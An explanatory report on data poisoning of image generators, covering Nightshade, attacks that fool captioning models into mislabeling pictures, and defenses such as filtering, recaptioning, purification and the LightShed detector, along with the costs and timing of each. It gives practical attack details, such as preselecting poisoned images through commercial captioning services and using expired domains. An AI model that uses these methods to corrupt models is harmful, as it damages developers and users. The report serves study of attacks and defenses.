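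Newer detectors may do better, but the evidence is incomplete. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes the huge number of possible triggers as an obstacle and proposes probing the model's cross-attention instead of looking for odd text. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and 3.5 and tests a defense against five attacks, but not against the semantic attack.

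### Are better models easier to backdoor?

Wang and colleagues argue that better models are easier to poison because they are better at combining several elements in one picture, which the attack requires. They compared Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5 with 10 percent poison. For the Midjourney pictures, the rate of copies rose from 18 percent on version 1.1 to 48 percent on 1.4, then fell to 45 percent on 1.5. They note that an earlier evaluation also rated 1.5 slightly below 1.4.

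These five versions of one model differ mainly in how long they were trained, and the last three are within about three points of each other. The result supports the claim for this attack and model family, but it can't show that SDXL or FLUX is easier to backdoor than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Other attacks show no steady trend across models. When Jang and colleagues poisoned every image in the general collection, the logo appeared in 28 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45 percent from SDXL and 24 percent from FLUX, though they warn that differences in design and resolution prevent a direct comparison. With 1 percent of a set of faces poisoned, the ControlNet attack worked better on Stable Diffusion 2 than on 1.5 (98 versus 64 percent), but with 5 percent poisoned it worked worse (74 versus 96 percent). Across its six goals, BadReward averaged 75 percent on SDXL and 71 percent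 on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 with DPO, and 67 percent on both with GRPO.

Whether the model can already draw what the attacker wants seems to matter more. BadReward's one clear failure was an attempt to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style, which the clean model did in none of 256 pictures. Flow-GRPO can only reward pictures that the model produces, so the poisoned reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

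## Can developers filter, relabel or clean poisoned images?

Developers already clean scraped data to get better pictures, and some of that cleaning also removes poison. Wu and colleagues note that developers typically discard image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.2, which indicates a poor match between picture and caption. Many also replace the captions. Most of the Nightshade experiments skipped these steps, so their success rates apply to developers who don't check their training data. Checking hashes doesn't help, because artists poison their pictures before any crawler finds them.

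### Scoring image-caption pairs

A filter gives each pair a score and discards the pairs beyond some cut-off. Recall is the share of the poison that the filter discards, and precision is the share of the discarded pairs that are poison. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that the filter discards. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 clean pairs and 100 poison samples, and discards 100 of the clean pairs and 47 of the poison samples. Its recall is 47 percent, its false positive rate is 10 percent, and its precision is 32 percent (47 out of 147). A stricter cut-off would raise the recall but also discard more clean pairs.

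Shan and colleagues tested two kinds of filter, with the false positive rate fixed at 10 percent. An alignment filter discards image-caption pairs whose caption matches the picture poorly, according to a model such as CLIP. A high-loss filter discards pairs on which an image generator makes an unusually large training error.

| Filter | Type of poison | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Wrong captions | 89% | 91% |
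| Alignment | Nightshade | 47% | 63% |
| High loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% |

The alignment filter catches most wrong captions because a picture of a cat is a poor match for "a dog running in snow". But a Nightshade picture of a dog still matches its caption, since the perturbation hardly changes the features that CLIP extracts. Training error is a weak signal because many clean pairs from the web, such as a picture of a bathtub captioned with the address of a plumbing shop, also produce large errors.

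A filter that removes 47 percent of Nightshade images also removes 10 percent of the clean images that would dilute them. If the ratio of poisoned to related clean images determines whether the attack succeeds, a Nightshade attacker needs 0.90/0.53, or about 1.7 times, as many samples as without the filter. The filter removes 89 percent of images poisoned with wrong captions, so an attacker who uses those needs 0.90/0.11, or about eight times as many.

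These results come from the team that designed the attack, and the filters they tested were general-purpose. A developer could build a detector specifically for Nightshade.

The precision figures are much too optimistic for a real dataset, because precision depends on how common the poison is. If poison makes up a share $s$ of the data, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\times\text{recall}}{s\times\text{recall}+(1-s)\times\text{false positive rate}}$$

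A filter with a recall of 47 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent can reach a precision of 63 percent only if more than a quarter of the tested pairs are poison. The estimate for attacking "dragon" was 12,480 poison samples among 600 million pairs. In that dataset, the same filter would discard about 5,900 poison samples and 60 million clean pairs, so only about one discarded pair in 10,000 would be poison.

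Shan and colleagues also considered checking for a sudden rise in images of one concept. But Nightshade needs only about 2 percent as many poison samples as there are related clean images, and a new film or fashion could easily cause a rise that small. The check makes more sense for a small update. In the example of 100,000 pairs with 104 related to dragons, adding 100 poison samples would nearly double the number of dragon-related pairs.

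### Replacing the captions

A developer who has a captioner describe every picture doesn't need to work out which captions are wrong. Wu and colleagues' survey covers 13 models, including eight documented ones from DALL·E 3 onward, and the developers of all eight used a captioner. They wanted better captions than alt-text, which is often poor, and the protection against poison is a side effect.

If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with the alt-text "a dog", the captioning model describes a cat, and its caption replaces the false one, so the picture is correctly labeled when the developer trains on it. Some wrong captions might survive if the developer keeps part of the original text. If the 5 percent of DALL·E 3's training mixture without machine-written captions came from the web unchanged, an attacker would need about 20 times as many mislabeled pictures to have the same effect as without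 recaptioning.

New captions don't remove clean-label poison, because the original captions were already correct. A captioner describes a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog, and the perturbation stays in the pixels. Shan and colleagues tried this defense with BLIP, an open captioner, and Wu and colleagues cite the result as showing that Nightshade is immune to captioners.

BLIP writes short captions, though, while newer captioners can describe a scene at length. Nightshade works partly because its captions are mainly about the target concept. Recaptioning a poisoned dog image with a paragraph that also describes the sofa and the light from the window would reduce that focus, but nobody seems to have measured how much this weakens the poison.

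### Fooling the captioner

Relabeling makes the developer dependent on the captioner, and Wu and colleagues designed an attack on this step. A captioner has an image encoder, which extracts features from a picture, and a language model, which writes a caption from those features. Suppose an attacker wants a model to draw statues when people ask for cats. The attacker's program adjusts the pixels of a statue photograph until its features are as close as possible to those of a cat photograph. It can change each pixel value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so people still see a statue.

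The captioner then describes a cat, and the developer trains on a picture of a statue captioned "cat". This has the same effect as dirty-label poison, except that the developer's own software wrote the wrong caption. The perturbation only has to mislead the captioner, because a mismatched picture and caption can corrupt any image generator trained on them. That is why the same images worked on models as different as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.

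Wu and colleagues counted a picture as mislabeled if the caption named the cat, didn't name the statue, and was scored by CLIP as closer to the cat photograph than to the statue photograph. They tested three open captioners that developers have used: LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. The attack succeeded on 71 to 73 percent of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89 to 93 percent from Photo-Concept-Bucket, which has many high-resolution photographs. The team thinks perturbations are easier to hide in detailed photographs than in pictures of single objects on blank backgrounds, which are common in LAION-Aesthetics.

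Changing the captioner's instructions made little difference, whether the team asked for a very short caption, the most detailed one possible, or one without speculation. The wrong captions were about as long as normal ones, at around 120 characters, so developers can't identify them by length.

Fine-tuning on the mislabeled image-caption pairs poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX with success rates of 94 to 99 percent, but a quarter of the data was poison, and the tests used only pictures that had already fooled the captioner. At a mislabeling rate of 72 percent, an attacker who wants 125 successful samples has to get about 174 pictures into the dataset.

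A developer could choose a captioner that the attacker can't inspect. OpenAI and Google used in-house captioners, while the other developers that published documentation used public ones. Perturbations made for one captioner rarely fool another, but Wu and colleagues computed perturbations against eight encoders at once, and these fooled LLaVA 73 percent of the time and BLIP-3 81 percent. They fooled CogVLM, which has a newer and differently trained encoder, only 19 percent of the time.

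They then tried two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's service mislabeled 42 percent of the pictures and Google's mislabeled 45 percent. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mislabeled pictures, the poisoning succeeded 82 percent of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73 percent with Google's.

An attacker can select successful pictures the same way before posting them, because these services charge only $0.60 to $1.50 to caption 1,000 pictures. An attacker can't do this with a captioner that a company keeps to itself. Google sells captions through its cloud platform, but it may have used a different captioner for its own image generator. Wu and colleagues informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that it judged the work to have no security impact.

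### Protecting the captioner

One way to protect a captioner is to give it a slightly compressed or blurred copy of each picture to describe, then attach the caption to the original. Wu and colleagues tested this on the four pairs of concepts for which their attack had worked best.

| Change to the copy | Pictures mislabeled | Poisoning success |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% |
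| Random noise | 26% | 58% |

Compression and blur stopped the basic attack completely, leaving the model failing the test no more often than a clean model, which fails about 9 percent of the time. This defense doesn't stop Nightshade, because its perturbation remains in the original picture. To counter it, a developer would have to compress or blur the training images themselves, and the model would then probably learn to draw compressed or blurry pictures.

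The team also tested four filters, with a false positive rate of 5 percent:

| Filter | Share of poison removed |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% |
| Caption quality | 1% |
| High loss | 45% |
| Alignment | 100% |

The quality filters fail because the picture and the caption are each good, and only the combination is wrong. The high-loss filter would leave about 69 of 125 poison samples, and in an earlier test without a filter, 50 samples per concept were enough for an 82 percent success rate. The researchers add that the clean pictures with high loss are likely to be the new or unusual ones that a model most needs in order to improve.

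The alignment filter performed even better than in Shan and colleagues' test with wrong captions, although it discarded half as large a share of the clean pairs. Machine-written captions probably match their pictures more consistently than web captions do, so mismatches are easier to detect.

These results are for an attacker who doesn't expect the defense. When Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows exactly which compression and filter the developer uses, the attack regained most of its success against both. The perturbations for unfamiliar captioners weren't designed to evade any defense, yet the alignment filter removed only 13 percent of them, and 70 to 83 percent still produced wrong captions after compression, blur or noise.

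A developer can also use several captioners. For SANA, Nvidia used more than one to caption each picture, then chose a caption at random, favoring those that CLIP rated as a closer match. Wu and colleagues imitated this with three captioners. When the choice was as random as the method allows, their attack mislabeled 38 percent of the pictures and still had a poisoning success rate of 60 percent. When the choice depended almost entirely on CLIP's ratings, those figures rose to 99 and 84 percent, because the attacker had computed the perturbations to mislead CLIP as well. Three captioners therefore help more when the choice between them is hard to predict.

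### Purifying every picture

DiffPure, a method first developed to protect image classifiers, adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. This tends to remove the perturbation too. Wu and colleagues ran DiffPure on a whole fine-tuning set, which included poison from an attacker who had prepared for other defenses. The share of poisoned pictures that the captioner mislabeled fell to 1.7 percent.

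DiffPure also removed detail from every picture, clean or poisoned, which made the captions worse. The average CLIP similarity between caption and original picture fell from 0.31 to 0.24. A developer who discarded pairs scoring below the usual cut-off of 0.2 would lose over 25 percent of the training set. A model trained on purified pictures and their captions was substantially worse than a normal one. DiffPure was also slow, taking more than 26 days to purify 50,000 pictures on an Nvidia Titan RTX, or about 45 seconds per picture.

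Part of this damage may be due to the software, since the team used DiffPure's standard settings with a model trained on ImageNet, an older collection of photographs. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used newer models that redraw an existing picture according to a prompt, which could be as simple as "Denoise the image". They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator on six protection schemes, including watermarks and Mist, a tool against style mimicry. They report that the method removed a wide range of perturbations, did better than specialized removal tools in all four comparisons, and worked better with more capable models.

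Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make two of the schemes resistant by including the denoising model when computing the perturbation, but the denoiser still removed the perturbation easily. In Wu and colleagues' results, by contrast, an attacker who knew the defense usually got around it. The difference suggests that knowing the defense helps an attacker much less when the defense redraws the whole picture.

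Nightshade isn't one of the six schemes, and it might not fail in the same way. The four open models in the study first compress a picture with an encoder, and Nightshade computes its perturbations to mislead such encoders. A model that starts from misleading features might redraw the dog with some cat in it. However, the method worked on Mist, which also targets diffusion models.

Someone has to judge how strongly the model should redraw the picture. A low setting may leave the perturbation in place, and a high one can change the content, such as a person's face. This trade-off may be acceptable for a mimic with 20 pictures, who can check every result and adjust the setting, but a developer can't do this for hundreds of millions of pictures. Even the researchers could afford to run GPT-4o on only part of the data in some of their case studies.

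### A detector trained on Nightshade pictures

It would take much less work to find the altered pictures first and leave the rest alone. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that anyone can download Nightshade. A developer can run the tool on clean pictures to make as many poisoned examples as it likes, each paired with its original. According to LightShed's project page, Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded over 8.8 million times.

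LightShed trains an autoencoder on these examples. A normal autoencoder learns to reproduce a picture, but this one learns to output only the perturbation and leave out what the picture shows. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes the steps that follow. The program measures the entropy $H$ of the output, a number that is higher the more varied its values are, and flags the picture as poisoned if the entropy exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It then subtracts the estimated perturbation from the picture. If $\tilde{x}$ is the poisoned picture and $\hat{\delta}$ is the output of the autoencoder, then

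$$\text{flag } \tilde{x} \text{ if } H(\hat{\delta})>\theta, \qquad x_{clean}=\tilde{x}-\hat{\delta}$$

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures (its recall) and none of the clean ones (a false positive rate of zero). If that result held for a developer who received 12,480 poisoned dragon pictures, LightShed would miss two or three.

A detector that produces no false positives in a test may still produce some in use. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 clean pictures, for instance, its true false positive rate could still be about 0.03 percent. Among 600 million pictures, that would mean 180,000 false alarms, many more than the number of poisoned dragons. A developer could do without that many pictures, though, whereas the filters in the Nightshade paper would wrongly remove 60 million.

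*Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, a study from the University of California, Davis, offers an explanation for why detection works so well. The researchers examined how Glaze and Nightshade perturbations appear inside a detector and in the frequency patterns of the images. They found regular, low-entropy structure that closely follows the content of the picture, so a network can learn to recognize it even though people can't see it. Applying one tool after the other, as the artist Mignon Zakuga does with her work, made the structure easier to detect.

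LightShed's main limit is that it needs examples of the poisoning techniques it detects. The project page describes it as detecting "known poisoning techniques". Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognize several of them, but that is easier than recognizing a technique for which the developer has no examples. This puts artists at a disadvantage, because a tool for thousands of people has to be public, while a single company or propagandist could keep its method private. LightShed also can't detect attacks that don't use perturbations, such as the pictures of bald presidents with red ties that Naseh and colleagues used.

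The code is available only on request and only for research, so a company would probably have to rebuild the method from the paper to use it. No major developer is known to have done so.

The Nightshade team doesn't appear to have published a technical answer to LightShed, and their project's home page contains no reply to it. Shan and colleagues say there that version 2.1 of Glaze includes changes "to resist a new attack", but this announcement appears below one about an award from September 2024, so the attack almost certainly predates LightShed. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who co-wrote LightShed, says on the project page that he sees the work as a chance for both sides to improve their defenses, and that his team wants to help artists get better tools.

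A future version of Nightshade could use less regular perturbations, which the researchers at Davis propose to explore. A developer could then generate new examples and retrain the detector. Artists can't change a picture that someone has already downloaded, so a developer could also wait for a better detector before using the pictures it has collected.

### The cost of cleaning a full dataset

Shan and colleagues point out that any defense has to work on billions of images. The table applies the figures from the experiments to a dataset of 600 million pictures, the size of LAION-Aesthetics:

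| Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Filter with a 10% false positive rate | 60 million clean pairs lost |
| Filter with a 5% false positive rate | 30 million clean pairs lost |
| One caption per picture from a commercial service | $360,000 to $900,000 |
| DiffPure on one Titan RTX | about 850 years |

The last figure equals about 7.5 million GPU hours, 50 times the GPU time used to train the first Stable Diffusion, though the hardware was different. An attacker needs about 94 seconds to make a Nightshade picture on the same type of card, twice as long as DiffPure takes to purify one. But the attacker has to process only the poisoned pictures, and making all 12,480 dragon pictures would take less than two weeks on one card.

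A developer would probably not purify every image. It already pays for captioning to improve quality, and a trained detector should need far less computation than DiffPure, which runs a long denoising process on each picture. The main burden of Nightshade for a careful developer may therefore be building a detector and keeping it up to date, which is a modest amount of work for a company the size of OpenAI.

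Developers can instead pay for pictures. According to DailyAI, the Nightshade team told critics that the tool's goal was to make this viable. In *Meet Nightshade* (The Markup, 2023), Keegan asked Shawn Shan, the tool's lead author, whether large-scale scraping might end now that companies such as Adobe and Getty advertise image generators trained only on licensed pictures. Shan replied that developers might stop scraping for a while but would probably keep doing it in the longer term because their models need to learn about new things.

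Licensed pictures could also be poisoned if they come from a library that accepts contributions from the public. But such a library can remove accounts and usually knows who its contributors are, so a poisoner would be less likely to stay anonymous there than on the open web.

Keegan also asked Shan what companies might do to stop Nightshade. Shan accepted that they could filter out the poisoned pictures, but added that "we also win in those cases", because artists didn't want anyone to train on those pictures. Shan and colleagues make the same argument in the Nightshade paper, saying that a detectable poison sample acts as a kind of do-not-train notice. Unlike existing notices, which depend on the developer's goodwill, it gives the developer a practical reason to comply.

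A filter that discards a poisoned picture still keeps the artist's work out of training, but a tool that removes the perturbation lets the developer keep the picture. If LightShed does this reliably, the developer can use the artist's work without permission and without the poison. LightShed's first author, Hanna Foerster, warned in a University of Cambridge statement that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. For an attacker who wants to damage a rival's model or spread propaganda, even a discarded picture is a failure.

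For now, the developer of a base model has little reason to restore the pictures it detects, because discarding 12,480 out of 600 million removes very little data. Restoring them would matter more if a large share of artists used Nightshade. It would also matter more to someone who wants to imitate one particular artist and has only 20 pictures to train on.

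## When does the poison take effect?

A poisoned picture can affect a model only if the developer collects it before the training run's data cutoff, the date after which the run takes in no new images. Posting the picture therefore does nothing to models that already exist, and users see any effect only when the developer releases the newly trained model. Shan confirmed to Keegan that it was too late for images that companies had already scraped.

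Suppose a developer collects a picture at time $c$, and training run $j$ has cutoff $K_j$ and leads to a release at $R_j$. The earliest moment at which the public could notice anything is

$$T=\min_j\{R_j : K_j\ge c\}$$

If training cutoffs come a year apart and each model is released four months after its cutoff, the wait between collecting an image and releasing a model trained on it is four to 16 months, or 10 on average. The yearly interval is an assumption, and four months is roughly the gap for one recent OpenAI model, described below.

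### From upload to release

An artist could have posted a Nightshade-altered picture of a dog in January 2024, when the Chicago team released the tool to the public.

The website may alter the file during upload. Before computing the perturbations, Shan and colleagues cropped their pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, which they give as the input size of diffusion models. A site that shrinks pictures, or a developer that crops them differently, could weaken the effect. Compression alone defeated the basic attack on captioners described earlier, so a site that recompresses uploads might disable that kind of poison before a crawler collects them.

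A crawler may download the picture the day after the artist posts it, three years later, or never. Until it does, the artist can still replace the picture with a better-poisoned one. After that, the developer has its own copy, which changes to the page won't affect.

The developer then selects what to train on, and may leave the picture out of one run but include it in the next. Filtering at this stage can stop the poison, but removing only some of it may not be enough. When Shan and colleagues filtered out the pictures with the highest training error, 159 of 300 poison samples remained on average, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5 percent. Checking for a sudden rise in one concept is also unreliable, because concept frequencies vary widely between ordinary samples. Between two random samples of 500,000 image-text pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19 percent of concepts differed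 in frequency by over 30 percent. Adding 300 poison samples changed the frequency of most attacked concepts by less than 30 percent.

New captions wouldn't stop our dog picture, whose caption is already correct. Recaptioning with BLIP lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 6 percent.

During training, the poisoned picture takes effect only if there are enough others like it to outweigh the clean dog pictures. The developer could look for pictures that would push the weights in unusual directions, but Shan and colleagues found less than 32 percent of the poison this way, with a false positive rate of 10 percent. A developer may also start training a new model from an older version's weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. The new model can then inherit the poison's effects even if its own training data no longer includes the poisoned picture.

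Internal testing comes next, and its value depends on what the developer tests for. The tests in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 use prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such as sexual, hateful or violent ones. A model that drew cats when asked for dogs could pass all of them. OpenAI presumably checks ordinary picture quality too, and would probably notice a failure on a word as common as "dog", but it could much more easily miss a rare trigger or a slight bias.

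Software around the released model can still hide the effect. OpenAI checks each generated picture and blocks those that violate its policies, so users might never see pornography caused by poisoning, but they would see a harmless wrong picture, such as a cat. A gradual release can also delay the effect for most users. Midjourney opened version 8 to testers in March 2026, but version 8.1 became the default only on June 10, according to Blake Crosley's *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026). Most users would have encountered any poison in it about three months after the first testers.

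### Which models could Nightshade have reached?

Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 both existed in 2023. Shan and colleagues had already attacked SDXL in their experiments, and Keegan's article, written when Nightshade was still only a paper, mentions DALL·E 3. LLM Reference's *Midjourney Models by Midjourney*, an online catalogue, dates Midjourney v6 to December 2023. The catalogue is a weak source for an exact date, but a month's error wouldn't matter much, because training takes time and the data cutoff must come before the release.

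The later OpenAI dates come mainly from Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* and OpenAI's own records. The table's last column covers pictures made with the public version of Nightshade.

| Model | Release | Could it have trained on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | 2023 | No |
| DALL·E 3 | 2023 | No |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | No |
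| Midjourney v6.1 | July 2024 | Unclear, cutoff unknown |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | Unclear, cutoff unknown |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | Unclear, cutoff unknown |
| Midjourney v7 | April 2025 | Unclear, cutoff unknown |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | Unclear, cutoff unknown |
| Midjourney v8 | March 2026 (test version) | Unclear, cutoff unknown |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Yes, if the December 2025 cutoff applies to images |
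| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 2026 | Probably, but cutoff unknown |
| ChatGPT Images 2.6 | November 2026 | Probably, but cutoff unknown |

Someone could still have poisoned the three models marked "No", because in 2022 anyone could post a picture of a cat captioned "dog" without any special tool. The entry for Midjourney v6 is correct only if the company didn't retrain the model later under the same name, which outsiders can't check.

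ChatGPT Images 2.0 is the only model in the table with a published cutoff later than January 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2025. If its training images have the same cutoff, our dog picture could have been among them, about 27 months after the artist posted it. But OpenAI might not have collected the picture, or might have filtered it out. OpenAI also declined to tell The Next Web whether the model uses diffusion, and a perturbation computed to mislead Stable Diffusion's encoder might have no effect on a model that processes pictures differently.

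Midjourney v8 may also have been trained from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation*, the company calls it a fundamentally new model. If that means training started from random weights, v8 didn't inherit any poison from v7's weights, though reused images could still have poisoned it.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 3's retirement on November 14, 2025, and on May 12, 2026, removed it from the API, which developers use to access OpenAI's models from their own software. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT Image 2 (the API version of Images 2.0) and two older GPT Image models as replacements. A DALL·E option remained in ChatGPT for a few more months. Zahn reported in Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) that OpenAI would remove it that day and replace it with ChatGPT Images.

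The replacements don't last long either. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT Image 1. GPT Image 2 has a version date of April 21, 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on February 10, 2027. OpenAI announced its successors, the two Images 2.6 models, on November 4, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). Successfully poisoning GPT Image 2 would therefore have had an effect for less than ten months, unless its successors inherited the error.

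### The advantage of acting second

The delay gives the developer an advantage that researchers first described for facial recognition. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) examined Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter people's photographs before they post them online. The alterations are meant to stop a model trained on those photographs from recognizing the same people in later, unaltered ones. Users alter each photograph once, but it then has to fool every model that anyone trains on it. A company can train a model specifically to resist a known tool. It can also keep the photographs and wait for better computer vision, even if it doesn't know about the tool. The researchers conclude that there can be no real arms race, because users can't update photographs that someone has already scraped.

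Applied to image generators, the argument has four premises:

1. Once a developer has collected a poisoned picture, the poisoner can't improve it.
2. The developer trains later, and can use detectors and models that didn't exist when the poisoner made the picture.
3. The developer can test the new model before the public sees it.
4. If the new model fails the tests, the developer can keep offering the old one.

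If all four hold, a poisoner has to get past private tests and defenses that nobody has invented yet, while the developer only has to find one working defense before release.

The history of Nightshade supports the second premise. LightShed, a trained detector, appeared in 2025, and a developer could apply it to pictures that artists had posted the year before. Shan and colleagues also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, which gave them time to prepare. Artists downloaded the tool 250,000 times in the first five days, and the companies could have downloaded it too.

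A later defense may also work against several older kinds of perturbation. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies textual inversion, in which a user teaches a model one new "word" from a few pictures. Most perturbations most strongly affect the training steps where the picture contains little or moderate noise, so the researchers trained only on the noisier steps. They also compressed the pictures and ignored the parts that didn't show the object being taught. This worked better than several earlier defenses against six kinds of poison, and the results matched those of training on clean pictures.

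A base model's developer couldn't copy this method as it stands. A generator has to learn to remove noise at every level, because it passes through all of them when it produces an image. Marking the relevant part of each picture is also easier with ten pictures than with a billion. But the study shows how people who come later can exploit a weakness shared by separately designed perturbations.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular tools for preventing style mimicry, which together had millions of downloads. Simple, widely available techniques such as upscaling a picture greatly weakened the protection, and the team's user study indicated that a mimic could bypass every existing tool. The results concern fine-tuning on one artist's work, which is the kind of mimicry Glaze is meant to prevent, so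 they don't give a success rate for Nightshade against a base model. However, they weaken the assumption that a perturbation will last until someone invents an advanced countermeasure.

### Attacking without feedback

The poisoner also learns very little from each attempt. Shan and colleagues could train a model from scratch in eight days on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, examine the results and adjust their method. Someone who posts poison for Midjourney has to wait for the next release. The three versions released after v6, up to v8, came at intervals of seven, nine and 11 months, so three attempts would have taken 27 months.

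If the new version still draws dogs correctly, the poisoner can't tell why. The crawler may have missed the poisoned pictures, a filter may have caught them, there may have been too few, or the training data's cutoff may have come before they were posted. An apparent success is ambiguous too, because image generators also make many mistakes without being poisoned.

A poisoner can practise on open models, for instance by checking whether a perturbation misleads Stable Diffusion's encoder or by trying several amounts of poison. But they can't learn this way what data a closed developer collects or how it filters that data.

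### Testing and going back

Midjourney and OpenAI keep older models available alongside new ones for a time. Midjourney lets users select a version in the prompt or in their settings. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model from the API. If a new release drew cats when asked for dogs, either company could in principle send users back to the previous version while it looked for the cause.

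A poisoned older model could still affect people who have chosen a newer version. When Midjourney made version 8.1 the default, the company was still training the new version of a feature that lets users supply a reference picture. Crosley reports that version 8 later accepted requests with a reference picture but passed them to version 7.

Going back to an earlier version of the model doesn't remove the poison from the training data. The developer loses the new version's improvements, and if it retrains on the same data without finding the poison, it will probably get the same error.

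### What waiting costs

A developer benefits most from acting second if it can wait. Facial recognition is close to the ideal case, because an old photograph of a person's face remains useful for years. Image generators need new images to stay current, which is why Shan expected scraping to continue.

A developer could, for example, hold every new picture for a year before training on it. If OpenAI had done this for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the cutoff would have moved from December 2025 to December 2024. The model would have lacked information about the products, people and events of 2025 unless it came from another source. Even a year might not have been long enough, since LightShed appeared more than a year after Nightshade.

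Most concepts don't need new pictures, though. A model that has learned dogs from a million images gains little from another thousand, so a cautious developer could leave recent dog pictures out. It can't do this for a phone or a cartoon character that didn't exist last year. These new concepts are also the most vulnerable, because they have few clean pictures and the earlier model has learned nothing about them that the poison must overcome. If the 2 percent relation held for a new character with 1,000 related images, about 20 Nightshade pictures would be enough, although nobody has shown that the relation extends to such small numbers.

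The developer also has to know that something is wrong. If a poisoning method is private and has gone unnoticed, waiting for a better detector doesn't help, because nobody will build one for it.

Shan and colleagues argue that the owner of a poisoned model can do little except return to an older version or pay for another full training run. They consider machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, impractical at this scale. Retraining is cheaper if the poison came in through an update, because the developer can start again from the weights it had before the update. If the developer knows only that the model no longer draws dogs correctly, it can also drop all the dog pictures in that update without working out which ones are poisoned.

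How much these replies help depends on what the poisoner wants. An artist who wants a picture to stay unusable forever has the same problem as users of Fawkes, because one successful defense at any later date makes the picture usable again. A saboteur needs only one bad release, and later defenses can't undo the damage it did while in use. New poison can also use new methods, so some kind of arms race over future pictures remains possible even if artists can no longer protect the old ones.

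### Does poison wear off?

Further training on clean images can weaken the poison without removing it. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then continued training it on randomly chosen clean images from LAION-5B. The attack's success rate fell as they added more clean images, but it was still 84 percent after 200,000.

The effect may be less durable than it sounds. If the 200,000 clean images had the usual mix of subjects, only about 330 related to the poisoned concept and could contradict the poison, fewer than the 500 poison samples. An update of 100 million images with the same mix would include more than 160,000 related ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether the error would survive that.

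There is reason to doubt that the poison would survive a large clean update. Recent training seems to outweigh older training, which at first helped the poison but should then help the clean data. A developer that knew which concept was affected could speed this up by deliberately adding clean pictures of it, whereas this test used random samples. In the BadReward study, clean preference data gradually weakened earlier poison.

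Clean updates probably work less well against a trigger that never occurs in clean data. For an ordinary concept, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a small update will happen to repair a model.

### Shorter routes

The delay is longest for the base models of large companies. Shan and colleagues report that companies such as NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI continuously train public models on new data for their own purposes, and that some online platforms sell such training as a service. These models could pick up poison sooner if their owners update them more often. They also tend to have a narrower purpose, so a poisoner who targets anime characters, for example, might face less unrelated data and have a better idea of where the company gets its pictures.

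A user who fine-tunes a private copy of a model can collect images, train on them and use the result on the same day. Glaze can therefore protect an artist against a mimic who downloads the pictures tonight. A poisoned add-on takes effect even sooner, when a user loads it, because its maker has already done the training.

Old lists of web addresses are another kind of exception. In split-view poisoning, an attacker puts a picture on an expired domain from such a list, and anyone who downloads a "2022" dataset a week later can get that picture. A model must still be trained on the dataset and released, but a researcher training a small model on part of LAION could finish in days.

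The owner of such a domain also avoids some of the disadvantages of acting first. If a new detector appears, the attacker that Carlini and colleagues describe can switch to a different perturbation for all later downloads, although anyone who downloaded the listed images before the switch keeps the older version. The owner also gets some of the feedback that an artist lacks, because the server's logs record when someone requested the pictures and how many.

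## Has a released image generator been shown to be poisoned?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which poisoned web images degraded or steered a public release of DALL·E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX or any of their successors. In the successful experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set and trained the model themselves.

In 2023, Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University said in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* that nobody had yet seen poisoning attacks on modern machine-learning models in the wild, but that it could be just a matter of time. The Actuaries Institute's *Untrainable*, written after Nightshade's release, calls it "untested in the real world". In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described damage to those systems as a possibility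 for future versions. None of these articles reports a systematic search, and none would include a poisoned model that nobody had recognized as one.

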